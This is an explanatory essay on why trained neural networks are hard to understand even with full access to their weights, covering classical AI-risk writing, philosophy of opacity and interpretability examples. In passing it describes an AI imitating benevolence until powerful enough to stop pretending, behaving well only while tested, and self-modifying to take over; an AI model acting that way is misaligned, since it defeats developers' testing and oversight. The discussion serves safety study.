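# Access without understanding: how trained neural networks are opaque, and what that means for alignment

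## Access and understanding as two separate things

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Programmers write the steps of the calculation, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in those steps. A large model has many billions of these numbers. Anyone with the file that stores them can read, copy and change every one, but nobody can say in general why a large network gives the answers it does.

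People call a machine "opaque" if it is sealed, but also if it is open to inspection and nobody understands it. The difference matters for alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its developers intend, including where they are not checking. Developers can do things to a network that no parent or employer can do to a person, such as run it again from exactly the same starting point, but they lack the understanding that engineers usually have of how their machines work.

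### What a trained network is

A neural network is built from units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) explains that a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and one more fixed number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, so a single pass from the first layer to the last turns an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text encoded as numbers, and the output is a probability for each word that might come next.

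In everyday usage, "the weights" includes the biases. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations are new for every input. A person who runs a network on a thousand sentences has one set of weights and a thousand sets of activations to look at.

### A network small enough to read

The standard teaching example takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, work through it in full. It has two units in the middle, h1 and h2, and one at the end:

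h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The expression max(0, …) is the cut-off at zero. Four weights of 1 lead into the middle layer, whose biases are 0 and −1. The weights leading out are 1 and −2, and the last bias is 0. The network therefore has nine numbers and only four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
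| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function logicians call "exclusive or." That description appears nowhere in the network. Somebody could copy out all nine numbers, and every activation for every input, without noticing that the network computes this function. To understand the network, they would have to get from the numbers to the description.

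The phrase "exclusive or" is also limited, because it describes the network only for inputs of 0 and 1. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1, inputs of 3 and 0 give −1, and the phrase explains neither result. A better account is that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate as the sum keeps growing. So even for a network of three units, an explanation can be short and correct over one range of inputs and fail outside it.

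The numbers in this example are also unusually easy to read because people picked them by hand. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers. If the weights into h2 were 0.37 and 0.37, its bias −0.37, and the weight leading out of it −5.41, the outputs would be the same to within rounding, but far fewer readers would recognize the exclusive or.

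### How training sets the numbers

Training needs examples with known right answers and a formula for how wrong the network is. One simple formula, the mean squared error, is the average over the examples of the squared gap between each output and the right answer. The gradient lists how much that error would change if each weight were changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

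The small network shows one such step. Put −1 in place of −2 in the last line, and the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the ordinary "or". Measured against the exclusive-or answers, the network is right three times and off by 1 in the last case, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The gradient for the altered weight comes to 0.5, which means that raising the weight makes the error worse. Training therefore lowers it. A step of half the gradient takes the weight from −1 to −1.25, and the error falls to about 0.14. With the other weights held still, more steps of the same kind carry it towards −2. (In real training all the weights move at once.)

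A person can carry out this procedure without knowing what h2 is for. As Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out, the examples specify what the network should output but not what the layers in between should do, which is why engineers call those layers "hidden". This hardly matters with two hidden units, but in a language model, training gives an enormous number of units roles that no person assigned.

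Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, separate the training procedure from the trained network. The procedure is well understood, and students in a first course on machine learning often write it themselves. The network's weights are open to inspection, but only in what Duede and Davey call a "numerically trivial sense". Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns, so the problem cannot be merely a lack of access. The two papers are compatible, because the update rule takes only a few lines to write, but its effect on a vast number of interacting weights over many steps is much harder to know.

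### Access, intelligibility and malleability

It helps to distinguish access, intelligibility and malleability. Access is the ability to read, copy, rerun or alter a system's internal parts, whether or not one knows what they do. Intelligibility, also called "understanding" here, is the degree to which people can give a short, correct account of why a system behaves as it does. Malleability is how easily people can change a system's behaviour in a direction they want.

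The word "short" matters in the definition of intelligibility. A printout of every weight, together with the rules of arithmetic, is in one sense a complete and correct account of each output, but no person can use it. Some networks have around a trillion weights. Someone reading one weight per second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to read them all, and would still have only a list of numbers.

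W. Ross Ashby made this point about large systems in general in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He wrote that an observer who receives all the information about such a system is overwhelmed, and should aim instead for knowledge that is partial but complete within itself. In multiplication, for example, the rules that even times even is even, even times odd is even, and odd times odd is odd cover little of the subject, but they determine whether the product of any two whole numbers is even or odd. The facts that 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16 are equally true, but they don't give the value of 4 × 8. A useful explanation of a network would have to be like the even and odd rules, partial but complete for the question it answers.

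A very large computation can still have a short explanation. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month, and the proof is too long for any person to check by hand. Duede and Davey note that Appel and Haken nevertheless knew exactly what the program was doing, and could in principle have said at any moment which case it had reached and how far the check had gone. They then imagine a neural network trained to judge the same 1,834 cases. Access to the network is as good as access to the program, and an onlooker might be able to say which case the network was processing, but not how it was judging that case.

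People can change a network whether or not they understand it. A person who understands the exclusive-or network can turn it into an "or" network by editing one number. Someone who doesn't know how it works can instead train it on the four right answers for "or", because a computer can calculate the gradient efficiently and exactly.

### Six cases

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

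| Case | Access | Intelligibility | Malleability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat with a broken dial | High: the cover comes off | High | Low until someone repairs the dial |
| Documented source code | High | High, but lower in very large programs | High, with some risk of breaking other parts |
| Compiled program without documentation | High: every instruction is readable | Low at first, higher after patient work | Small patches are feasible, large changes hard |
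| Sealed code known only to its author | None for outsiders, full for the author | Low for outsiders, high for the author | Low for outsiders, high for the author |
| Trained network | Full for the holder of the weights, slight for someone who can only send it text | Low overall, better for some parts | High for many behaviours, uneven for others |
| Living brain | Low: partial recordings, no copying or rerunning | Low overall, better for some parts | Moderate: teaching works, slowly and unreliably |

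A thermostat can be open to inspection and thoroughly understood and still not do what its owner wants. The brain is nearly the reverse case, since people taught children and trained animals for thousands of years before anyone had heard of a neuron. A compiled program, meaning one that another program has translated into machine instructions, seems closest to a trained network because both are open to inspection and hard to follow. Unlike a trained network, though, a compiled program began as something a person wrote in a form that people could read, so there is an account to recover.

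Whether a program is accessible and intelligible depends on who is examining it. The person who wrote a closed-source program can read its source code, but customers cannot. Similarly, the developer of a commercial language model has its weights, while most users see only its replies.

Access also comes in degrees rather than being a yes-or-no matter, and a small gap in it can matter a good deal. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a small network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any that respond identically to every input at the moment when an experimenter reads the answer. On φ, a measure of how far a system's parts work as an integrated whole, the looped network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero, but no number of such trials from outside can tell them apart. Recording the units helps, but if just one unit goes unrecorded, mechanisms whose φ differs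 by as much as 1.13 bits can still produce the same data. These are tiny artificial systems, and the result concerns only one property.

### Where "black box" and "white box" come from

Ashby traced the problem of the black box to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltages to the inputs and observe the outputs, and has to deduce what is inside. Sometimes the problem was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the same problem arose everywhere, including for a clinician testing a brain-damaged patient's speech and a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the mechanism that links it to the latch. In all of these cases, the obstacle to understanding is that the observer can't see inside,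 so there was little reason to distinguish access from understanding.

In the preface he added in 1961 to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, called "black box" and "white box" "figurative expressions of not very well determined usage". He used "black box" for a device that performs a definite operation on its input by a structure we do not necessarily know, and "white box" for one in which we have built the relation between input and output ourselves, to a definite structural plan. He needed the two terms to describe a practical method for copying an unknown device. The method feeds the same random noise into the unknown device and a set of known ones, compares the outputs, and adjusts the mix of known devices until together they behave like the unknown one. Wiener remarked that the copy's internal structure might be vastly different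 from the original's.

A trained network does not fit either definition well. Anyone with access to it can read every connection and weight. But engineers planned only its layout, and training produced the relation between its inputs and outputs without anyone designing it.

Present-day writers each use one half of the old meaning. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, "white-box access" means being able to record what goes on inside a network. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, a black box is a model whose inner workings people do not understand. The same network can therefore be a white box in the first sense and a black box in the second. Confusion starts when a writer shows that a network fits one sense and then draws conclusions that depend on the other. In AI safety, the choice of words is also disputed, and Byrnes (2023) gave a whole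 section to it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

### Two open questions

Writers on AI risk worried about opaque systems long before large language models existed. Some may have meant that nobody would be able to look inside a dangerous system, and others that people could look but not understand what they saw. Only the second worry applies to today's networks, at least for people who have the weights.

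The other question is whether the distinction changes how hard alignment looks. One hopeful argument is that developers can copy, rerun and retrain a network at will, which nobody has ever been able to do with another human being. The opposing worry is that good behaviour under test can have more than one cause, and a developer who cannot explain the behaviour may not know which cause is at work, or whether it will still operate once the testing stops. The disagreement is largely about how much access can achieve without understanding.

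## What classical AI-risk writing meant by transparent and opaque

Before large language models existed, much of the writing on AI risk came from two small organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their writers classed AI methods as transparent or opaque, and counted neural networks as opaque. By "transparent" they nearly always meant intelligible. Several also knew that a person can read every part of a system and still not understand it. But they seldom asked how useful it would be to read, copy and rerun a system without understanding it.

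### A bank, a lawsuit and two kinds of algorithm

In their chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and out of ten applicants whom human judges rate as equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

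According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, some kinds of algorithm would make this easier to explain than others. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, and a Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others. An auditor inspecting either one might discover that it uses addresses to mark down people who were born or used to live in poor areas. If the bank uses a complicated neural network, or a program bred by repeated random variation and selection, they think it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, the algorithm judges people by race.

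Everyone in this story has access to the algorithm, since the bank owns it and can open the file whenever it likes. "Transparent to inspection" therefore describes intelligibility, or what an inspector would learn by looking. A paragraph later, though, the paper makes the much stronger claim that nobody knows why a loan applicant was rejected "and nobody can find out even in principle".

That claim is wrong about neural networks in general. The ten applications are already a small experiment. If five of the applicants were white and five black, an algorithm that picked five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking all the white applicants, so the result is fair evidence that something in the algorithm tracks race. It doesn't show which input is responsible, but the bank can test for that by changing only the address on a rejected application and running the network again, then doing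 the same for thousands of applications and every other field. If decisions change when the address does and rarely otherwise, the bank has identified the input responsible without understanding any of the network's weights. This method can miss cases where the network combines several fields and changing any one of them has little effect. But it would still detect reliance on the address, which is the explanation Bostrom and Yudkowsky give for the transparent algorithm.

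The blog post *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) objects to this same phrase. It grants that calling neural networks opaque expresses an important truth, but says that "black box" and "impossible to find out even in principle" obscure that truth. It attributes most of the difficulty to the complexity of the information that a trained network encodes. It also expresses confidence that at least some people at MIRI avoided the confusion, and the older texts support this.

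### What an inspector was supposed to find

The loan case concerns fairness in a narrow task. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also had a more ambitious use for inspection, which was to check a general AI working on problems its makers never foresaw. They compare this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they had thought of would have played no better than they did. They could still be confident that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Similarly, Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, nobody could predict each action of a general AI, but someone inspecting its design might be able to verify that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical.

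Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Singularity Institute, that inspecting Deep Blue can't establish that it will beat Kasparov, but might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They added that because code runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic, people might obtain strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even as it rewrites its own code, without any guarantee that a particular plan will succeed.

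The paper sets such a high standard for two reasons. A dangerous AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour would prove little. And an AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its code in a row, every one of which would have to avoid catastrophe. If each change independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total near 1 per cent, the chance per change would have to be about one in a hundred million. Proof looks attractive because, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, it would take some 300 million trial changes without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low.

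Deep Blue is an easy case, however, because people wrote its search procedure and most of its rules for scoring a position. An inspector would know what to look for and roughly where. A trained network runs on the same kind of chip, but no programmer wrote its goal in a line of code, so an inspector could check every multiplication without finding anything to use in the proof.

Yudkowsky and colleagues valued determinism as a foundation for proof, but it is also useful for experiments, a use the 2010 paper doesn't discuss. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, an experimenter can change one thing, run it again, and attribute any difference in output to that change. The experimenter doesn't need a proof, or even a theory, to do this.

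### Building a mind without understanding it

Yudkowsky had argued for understanding AI before building it in a 2008 blog post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It opens with a conversation in which a man praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky tells him that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He argues that ignorance is a fact about the observer's state of mind and can't be what makes a network work.

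The post goes through five popular proposals for creating AI, including buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the best neural network on it, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet, duplicating a brain part by part, and evolving a mind by brute force. Yudkowsky thought they all appealed to people as ways to avoid having to understand intelligence. He wrote that duplicating a brain and evolving a mind would both work without that understanding, given enough time and resources, but he objected that the builder would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

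When the post appeared again in a discussion series, under the heading *seq rerun artificial mysterious intelligence*, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, since machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that nobody can explain. The reader turned out to be right about building. But Yudkowsky's other point remains unanswered, because a network can perform extremely well on every test its makers thought of, and they may still be unable to predict what it will do in a situation they didn't think of.

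Robin Hanson, the economist who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, made a different objection. He argued that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them requires mastering the details. The two men disagreed about whether a short account of intelligence exists. If Hanson is right about minds, an inspector with perfect access might never find one, because there is no compact theory to find. A builder who waits for insight may then wait indefinitely, and whatever can be learned from partial accounts and experiments becomes much more valuable.

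### Muehlhauser's spectrum

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described a common view about transparency and then raised doubts about it. The view is that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and understanding the system allows further checks, but many of the most capable methods are among the hardest to understand. He arranged methods along a spectrum from black box to transparent. Neural networks and evolved programs are near the black-box end. Logic-based systems, whose programmers write each fact and rule as a statement with an exact meaning, are near the transparent end, and decision trees and Bayesian networks are in between.

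The older writers he quotes mostly say explicitly that people have access to these programs but don't understand them. In 1977, Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms and buckets but not enough to stop them. She wanted programs to be intelligible and explicit, so that their workings would not be "buried in the code", which assumes that someone has the code. Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI, with its hand-written rules and searches, were trivial compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms. He thought people can know that such a program works, and can test it on many cases, but typically will never know exactly how it works. In a 1999 engineering paper, Rodvold listed what a network contains (weights, connections and so on) and remarked that developers learn little from inspecting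 these about why they get a certain result.

Julia Galliers went further in 1988, contrasting logical axioms with ordinary computer code. She argued that important properties of code often belong to the system as a whole, so nobody can isolate the effect of one part. By her standard, even a well-maintained program isn't transparent. Muehlhauser quoted a description of "technically transparent" systems that are so complex they might as well be black boxes. His spectrum therefore ranks systems by how well people can understand them in practice.

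Even the more transparent systems had only partial guarantees. Engineers had used formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, on flight controls, pacemakers and parts of operating systems. But they applied such methods to only about a tenth of CICS, a large software project often cited as a success for them. The proofs also depend on whoever writes the specification to foresee the dangerous conditions, and a safety engineer whom Muehlhauser quotes doubted that anyone could foresee them all.

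Muehlhauser's closing questions weaken the division further. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear whether that holds with 100,000 of each. He also asked how much transparency is built into a system and how much depends on the tools for inspecting it. His survey mentions two early tools for turning access to a trained network into understanding. One extracts readable rules from the network, and the other searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit.

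Readers discussed the survey in a LessWrong forum thread of the same title, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One proposed that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about its behaviour, and a black box if they can't. Another illustrated the value of transparency with quicksort, a standard method for putting lists in order. On a random list of 1,000 items, quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average, but its simplest version makes 499,500 if the list is already in order. A tester who tries 1,000 random lists will almost certainly miss that case, but an attacker who reads the program can construct it. The example works because quicksort is short enough to understand by reading it. A programmer who disagreed thought source code could do harm, because reviewers learn from comments and variable names what a passage is supposed to do and are then less inclined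 to test whether it does.

### Brain emulation, the early case of access without understanding

These writers had to consider access separately from understanding because of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular brain by copying its structure. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before AI written from scratch. Yudkowsky expected the reverse, though Sotala's summary of their debate describes this disagreement as modest.

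In a footnote to the MIRI survey, Muehlhauser observed that if people could build an emulation today, it would be mostly a black box, "even though all its bits of information would be stored in a computer" and open to search tools. People would have access to its contents without understanding them. He also predicted that neuroscience would probably make a lot of progress before anyone built an emulation, and that a working one would speed it up again, so the human brain would rapidly become more transparent. He therefore saw that access can produce understanding. An emulation would help because an experimenter could record every simulated cell, silence one, and replay the same second of thought, none of which is possible in a living person.

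The 2010 Singularity Institute paper had already listed "stable brain emulations" as one route to safe AI, and proposed that neuroscientists could look into emulating particular people whose motivations are known. This is at odds with the hope of getting guarantees by inspecting code, since nobody could read a person's motives in a brain scan any better than a network's goals in its weights. Trust in an emulation would have to come from knowing the original person, and a neural network trained from random starting numbers has no such original.

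Some writers argued that it would be safer if brain emulations, or "uploads", came first. An upload would start out with human values, and if it ran faster than a biological brain, it could help monitor other AI systems. But the same writers worried that uploads would be too easy to alter. Without any theory of intelligence, someone could copy an upload many times, vary the copies at random, keep the most intelligent, and repeat. The average random change would damage the copy, and because brains are poorly understood, nobody could be sure that a change that raised intelligence had left the upload's values intact. One suggestion was to leave long gaps between rounds so that the improved uploads could work out how to make the next round less corrupting.

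An obvious objection was that partial brain scans might help engineers build better neural networks long before anyone had scanned a whole brain. Those networks would not be copies of any particular person, so the safety that people hoped for from emulations would not carry over to them.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, presumably so that each would have competitors. This argument depends on the number of emulations, not on the character of any one of them. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario than their main one, that emulation is safer if it comes early, while slow computers still make its effects gradual. They also considered who would have access. If thieves can easily take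 over other people's computing power, emulation looks destabilising, and publishing the technology openly helps only if people can keep their computers secure.

Ethics also complicates the use of access. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that, as far as the programs themselves are concerned, people may "change, copy, terminate, delete, or use computer programs" as they please, because present programs are widely agreed to have no moral status. They also hold that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. On that principle, making a conscious emulation relive a frightening hour a thousand times would be as serious as doing the same to a person. This may be partly why writers on emulation did not treat unlimited experiments as purely an advantage.

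### Finer lines in the philosophy of computing

Philosophers of science came to the problem by studying computer simulations of systems such as the climate. The scientist usually has the program on her own machine, so secrecy can't be why she doesn't fully understand it.

Under the standard definition, which Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for judging its results. The definition ties opacity to a particular person, much as Yudkowsky had tied ignorance to the observer. Humphreys had earlier suggested that an opaque process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step.

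Creel disputes this in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She points out that even simple calculations run too fast to follow live, yet people understand them well afterwards. A program's length is what stops a person from checking it, and even someone who did check every step might not know how the steps combine to produce the result. Tracing one input through to its output is not enough either, because the path may be unusually easy, such as a failure that immediately produces an error message.

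Creel sets aside both secrecy and lack of training, and distinguishes three forms of transparency for skilled people who have the system in front of them:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings that procedure about, which she says takes more than being able to read the code.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware.

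Run transparency can matter even when the program is correct. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope's electronics, and studying the code won't reveal the fault. Someone can also have one of the three forms of transparency without another. By Creel's standard, a person who copied out every activation of the exclusive-or network without noticing what it computes would lack functional transparency. She thinks people who can trace every unit in a network that classifies pictures lack it too.

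In 2016, Jenna Burrell classified opacity by its causes. According to *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine, 2022), her classification says an algorithm may be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because the observer lacks technical knowledge, or because of how algorithms operate at the scale on which people apply them. Burrell attributed the last of these to a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and "human styles of semantic interpretation" (quoted in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson et al., 2022). Anders Søgaard and others have since looked more closely at which features of a network make it opaque.

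The cause of opacity matters because different causes need different remedies, as *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) argues for computer systems generally. In the loan case, a court order could overcome secrecy, and an expert witness could make up for the lawyers' lack of training. Neither would help with a network that the bank's own engineers can't explain. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes a similar distinction using a rejected credit card application. Opacity is "shallow" if the bank could find out the reason but doesn't tell the customer, "standard" if the bank's analysts don't know the reason either, and "deep" if no expert could ever remove the opacity.

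Facchini and Termine's use of "access" can mislead. For them, a person has epistemic access to an element of a system if she has worked out where it is and what role it plays in the whole. Somebody who can read every weight of a network but doesn't know what any of them does would still face what they call access opacity. They distinguish this from link opacity, where a model predicts a phenomenon well but scientists can't learn enough from it about what causes the phenomenon, and from semantic opacity, which concerns the meaning of what a system has learned.

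| | The onlooker can't see inside | The onlooker can see inside but doesn't understand |
|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy | Scale, or the onlooker's lack of training |
| Müller | Shallow opacity | Standard and deep opacity |
| Creel | Set aside | Missing functional or structural transparency |
| Facchini and Termine | Access opacity due to the designers' policies | Access opacity due to complexity or lack of skill; semantic opacity |

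Facchini and Termine also criticize the habit of treating rules and decision trees as transparent and networks as opaque. They write that scientists who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network can also show how something built like a brain might carry out the process. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision tree and a network equally useless. The loan case looks clear-cut partly because the auditor wants to know which inputs count against an applicant, and a small decision tree shows that well.

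Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that neural networks are "fully transparent" as mathematics but in general unintelligible, a point he later repeated with Davey.

### Did the older writers miss the distinction?

Classical AI-risk writers mostly did not mistake "hard to understand" for "impossible to look into", though they have been accused of it. Muehlhauser in his footnote, the engineers he quotes, and Yudkowsky in his remarks on duplicating brains all assume that someone could have full access to a system and still not know how it works. The phrase "even in principle" in the loan chapter is an exception, and an unfortunate one, because it appears in the example that introduces newcomers to the subject.

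These writers can more fairly be criticised for noticing the distinction and then making very little use of it. One could argue that this did no harm because safety needed understanding anyway, and for the Singularity Institute's own programme that seems right. The Institute wanted guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, and a network that people can read but not understand provides these no better than a sealed box would. Rerunning the system doesn't remove the Institute's worry about imitation either. A system that behaves well only because it is under test will do so each time somebody repeats the test, and experimenters learn more only if they find a condition that makes it act differently.

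Much safety work doesn't require a guarantee, though. The bank could track down a biased input by experiment, and a regulator might reasonably be satisfied with that. Access can also lead people to an understanding they didn't start with. Duede's paper describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. They then used gradients to find the three measurements that affected the prediction most, and from these they defined a new quantity and framed a conjecture. The network's success could not justify the conjecture, which needed its own proof, but the mathematicians had learned which measurements to study without ever understanding the network.

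The older division was more misleading for comparisons between AI and people. Muehlhauser called the human brain mostly a black box and put neural networks at the same end of his spectrum. Someone using the spectrum to decide whether to trust a person or a network with a task would conclude that the two are about equally obscure, and would miss how much more access people have to the network than to the brain.

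Muehlhauser was comparing ways to build AI. Logical systems, Bayesian networks and neural networks are all software that people can copy and rerun, so access could not have helped anyone choose among them. The comparison with people became more pressing once neural networks had overtaken the other methods. The common view, as he presents it, favours investing both in transparent methods and in techniques that make opaque methods more transparent. The latter describes today's interpretability research well, so his survey did not steer researchers away from studying the insides of networks.

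Classical AI-risk writers' treatment of malleability seems lopsided. They recognised that software is easier to alter than a brain, but saw this mainly as an advantage for the AI. Hanson's 2013 summary of Yudkowsky's position was that an AI's ability to change its own mental architecture might let a small project take over the world, perhaps in a weekend. Developers can alter the same software, including while it is still too weak to resist, but the older writers gave this little weight. One possible defence is that an AI would understand its own design and its developers might not. That is plausible for a system built from a clear theory, as Yudkowsky hoped the first ones would be. But a trained network doesn't come with an explanation of its own weights, and would have to work one out much as people do.

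So the older writers' mistake was more an omission than a confusion. It mattered little while the aim was to prove an AI safe from its design, but it matters more now that the systems in use are networks nobody designed in detail. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster still emphasizes the missing understanding.

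## Why seeing every number does not explain a network

The file that stores a language model's weights consists mostly of long tables of numbers. It may name the layers, but it contains no notes on what any unit is for, because nobody decided that. In ordinary software, a programmer usually stores a person's age in a variable named something like "age", which gives later readers a place to start. Someone studying a network has to guess what a unit does from the inputs that activate it, and the guess can be wrong even if they have recorded everything and can break any part to see what happens.

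### A chip with every wire in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. Other engineers had photographed it under a microscope and worked out its wiring, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The simulated chip could start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as an animal's three behaviours. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, all of it available to them.

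Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next one. The part that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A good method of analysis should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

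Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, by jamming each one on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for exactly one. Transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, so one that only Donkey Kong needs isn't specialized for Donkey Kong. Presumably that game needs the transistor's job during start-up and the others don't.

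The other methods did no better:

| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" with different places in the wiring | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The ones examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
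| Measuring which transistors switch together | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination across many | Brain recordings look much the same, and the pattern did not reveal any function |
| Averaging activity over regions | Region-specific rhythms, like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | Some true links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | It missed a real link in the other direction and found a false one between two parts of the decoder |
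| Boiling all the activity down to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

The wiring diagram was still valuable, because no one could have built the simulation without it. The simulation ran the games whether or not the person running it knew about adders. Access can therefore achieve a lot even though it explains little by itself.

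The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naïve, and they simulated only the start of each game, so many of the chip's functions may never have been used. They thought the damage experiments would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Someone who holds a network's weights can get closer to that kind of experiment, because she can run any input as often as she likes. But Jonas and Kording also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and nobody has a list of parts to search for in a language model.

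### Concepts that share neurons

Each transistor in the 6502 at least does one job, but a single unit (or "neuron") in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, while a single concept is spread over many units. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

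Two units are enough to show how this works. Treat their activations as a point on a sheet of paper, allow negative values, and give each of three concepts an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For A the total is 1. For B and C it is −0.5, which becomes 0, so the next layer detects A at full strength and nothing else. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer detects each at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the next layer detects nothing. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most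 pairs of things people write about.

Suppose an inspector looks at one unit at a time. The first unit reads −0.5 for both B and C, and the second reads 0 both when A is present and when nothing is. The readings are exact, but neither unit has a single meaning. To interpret them, the inspector needs to know the three directions, which aren't labeled in the activations.

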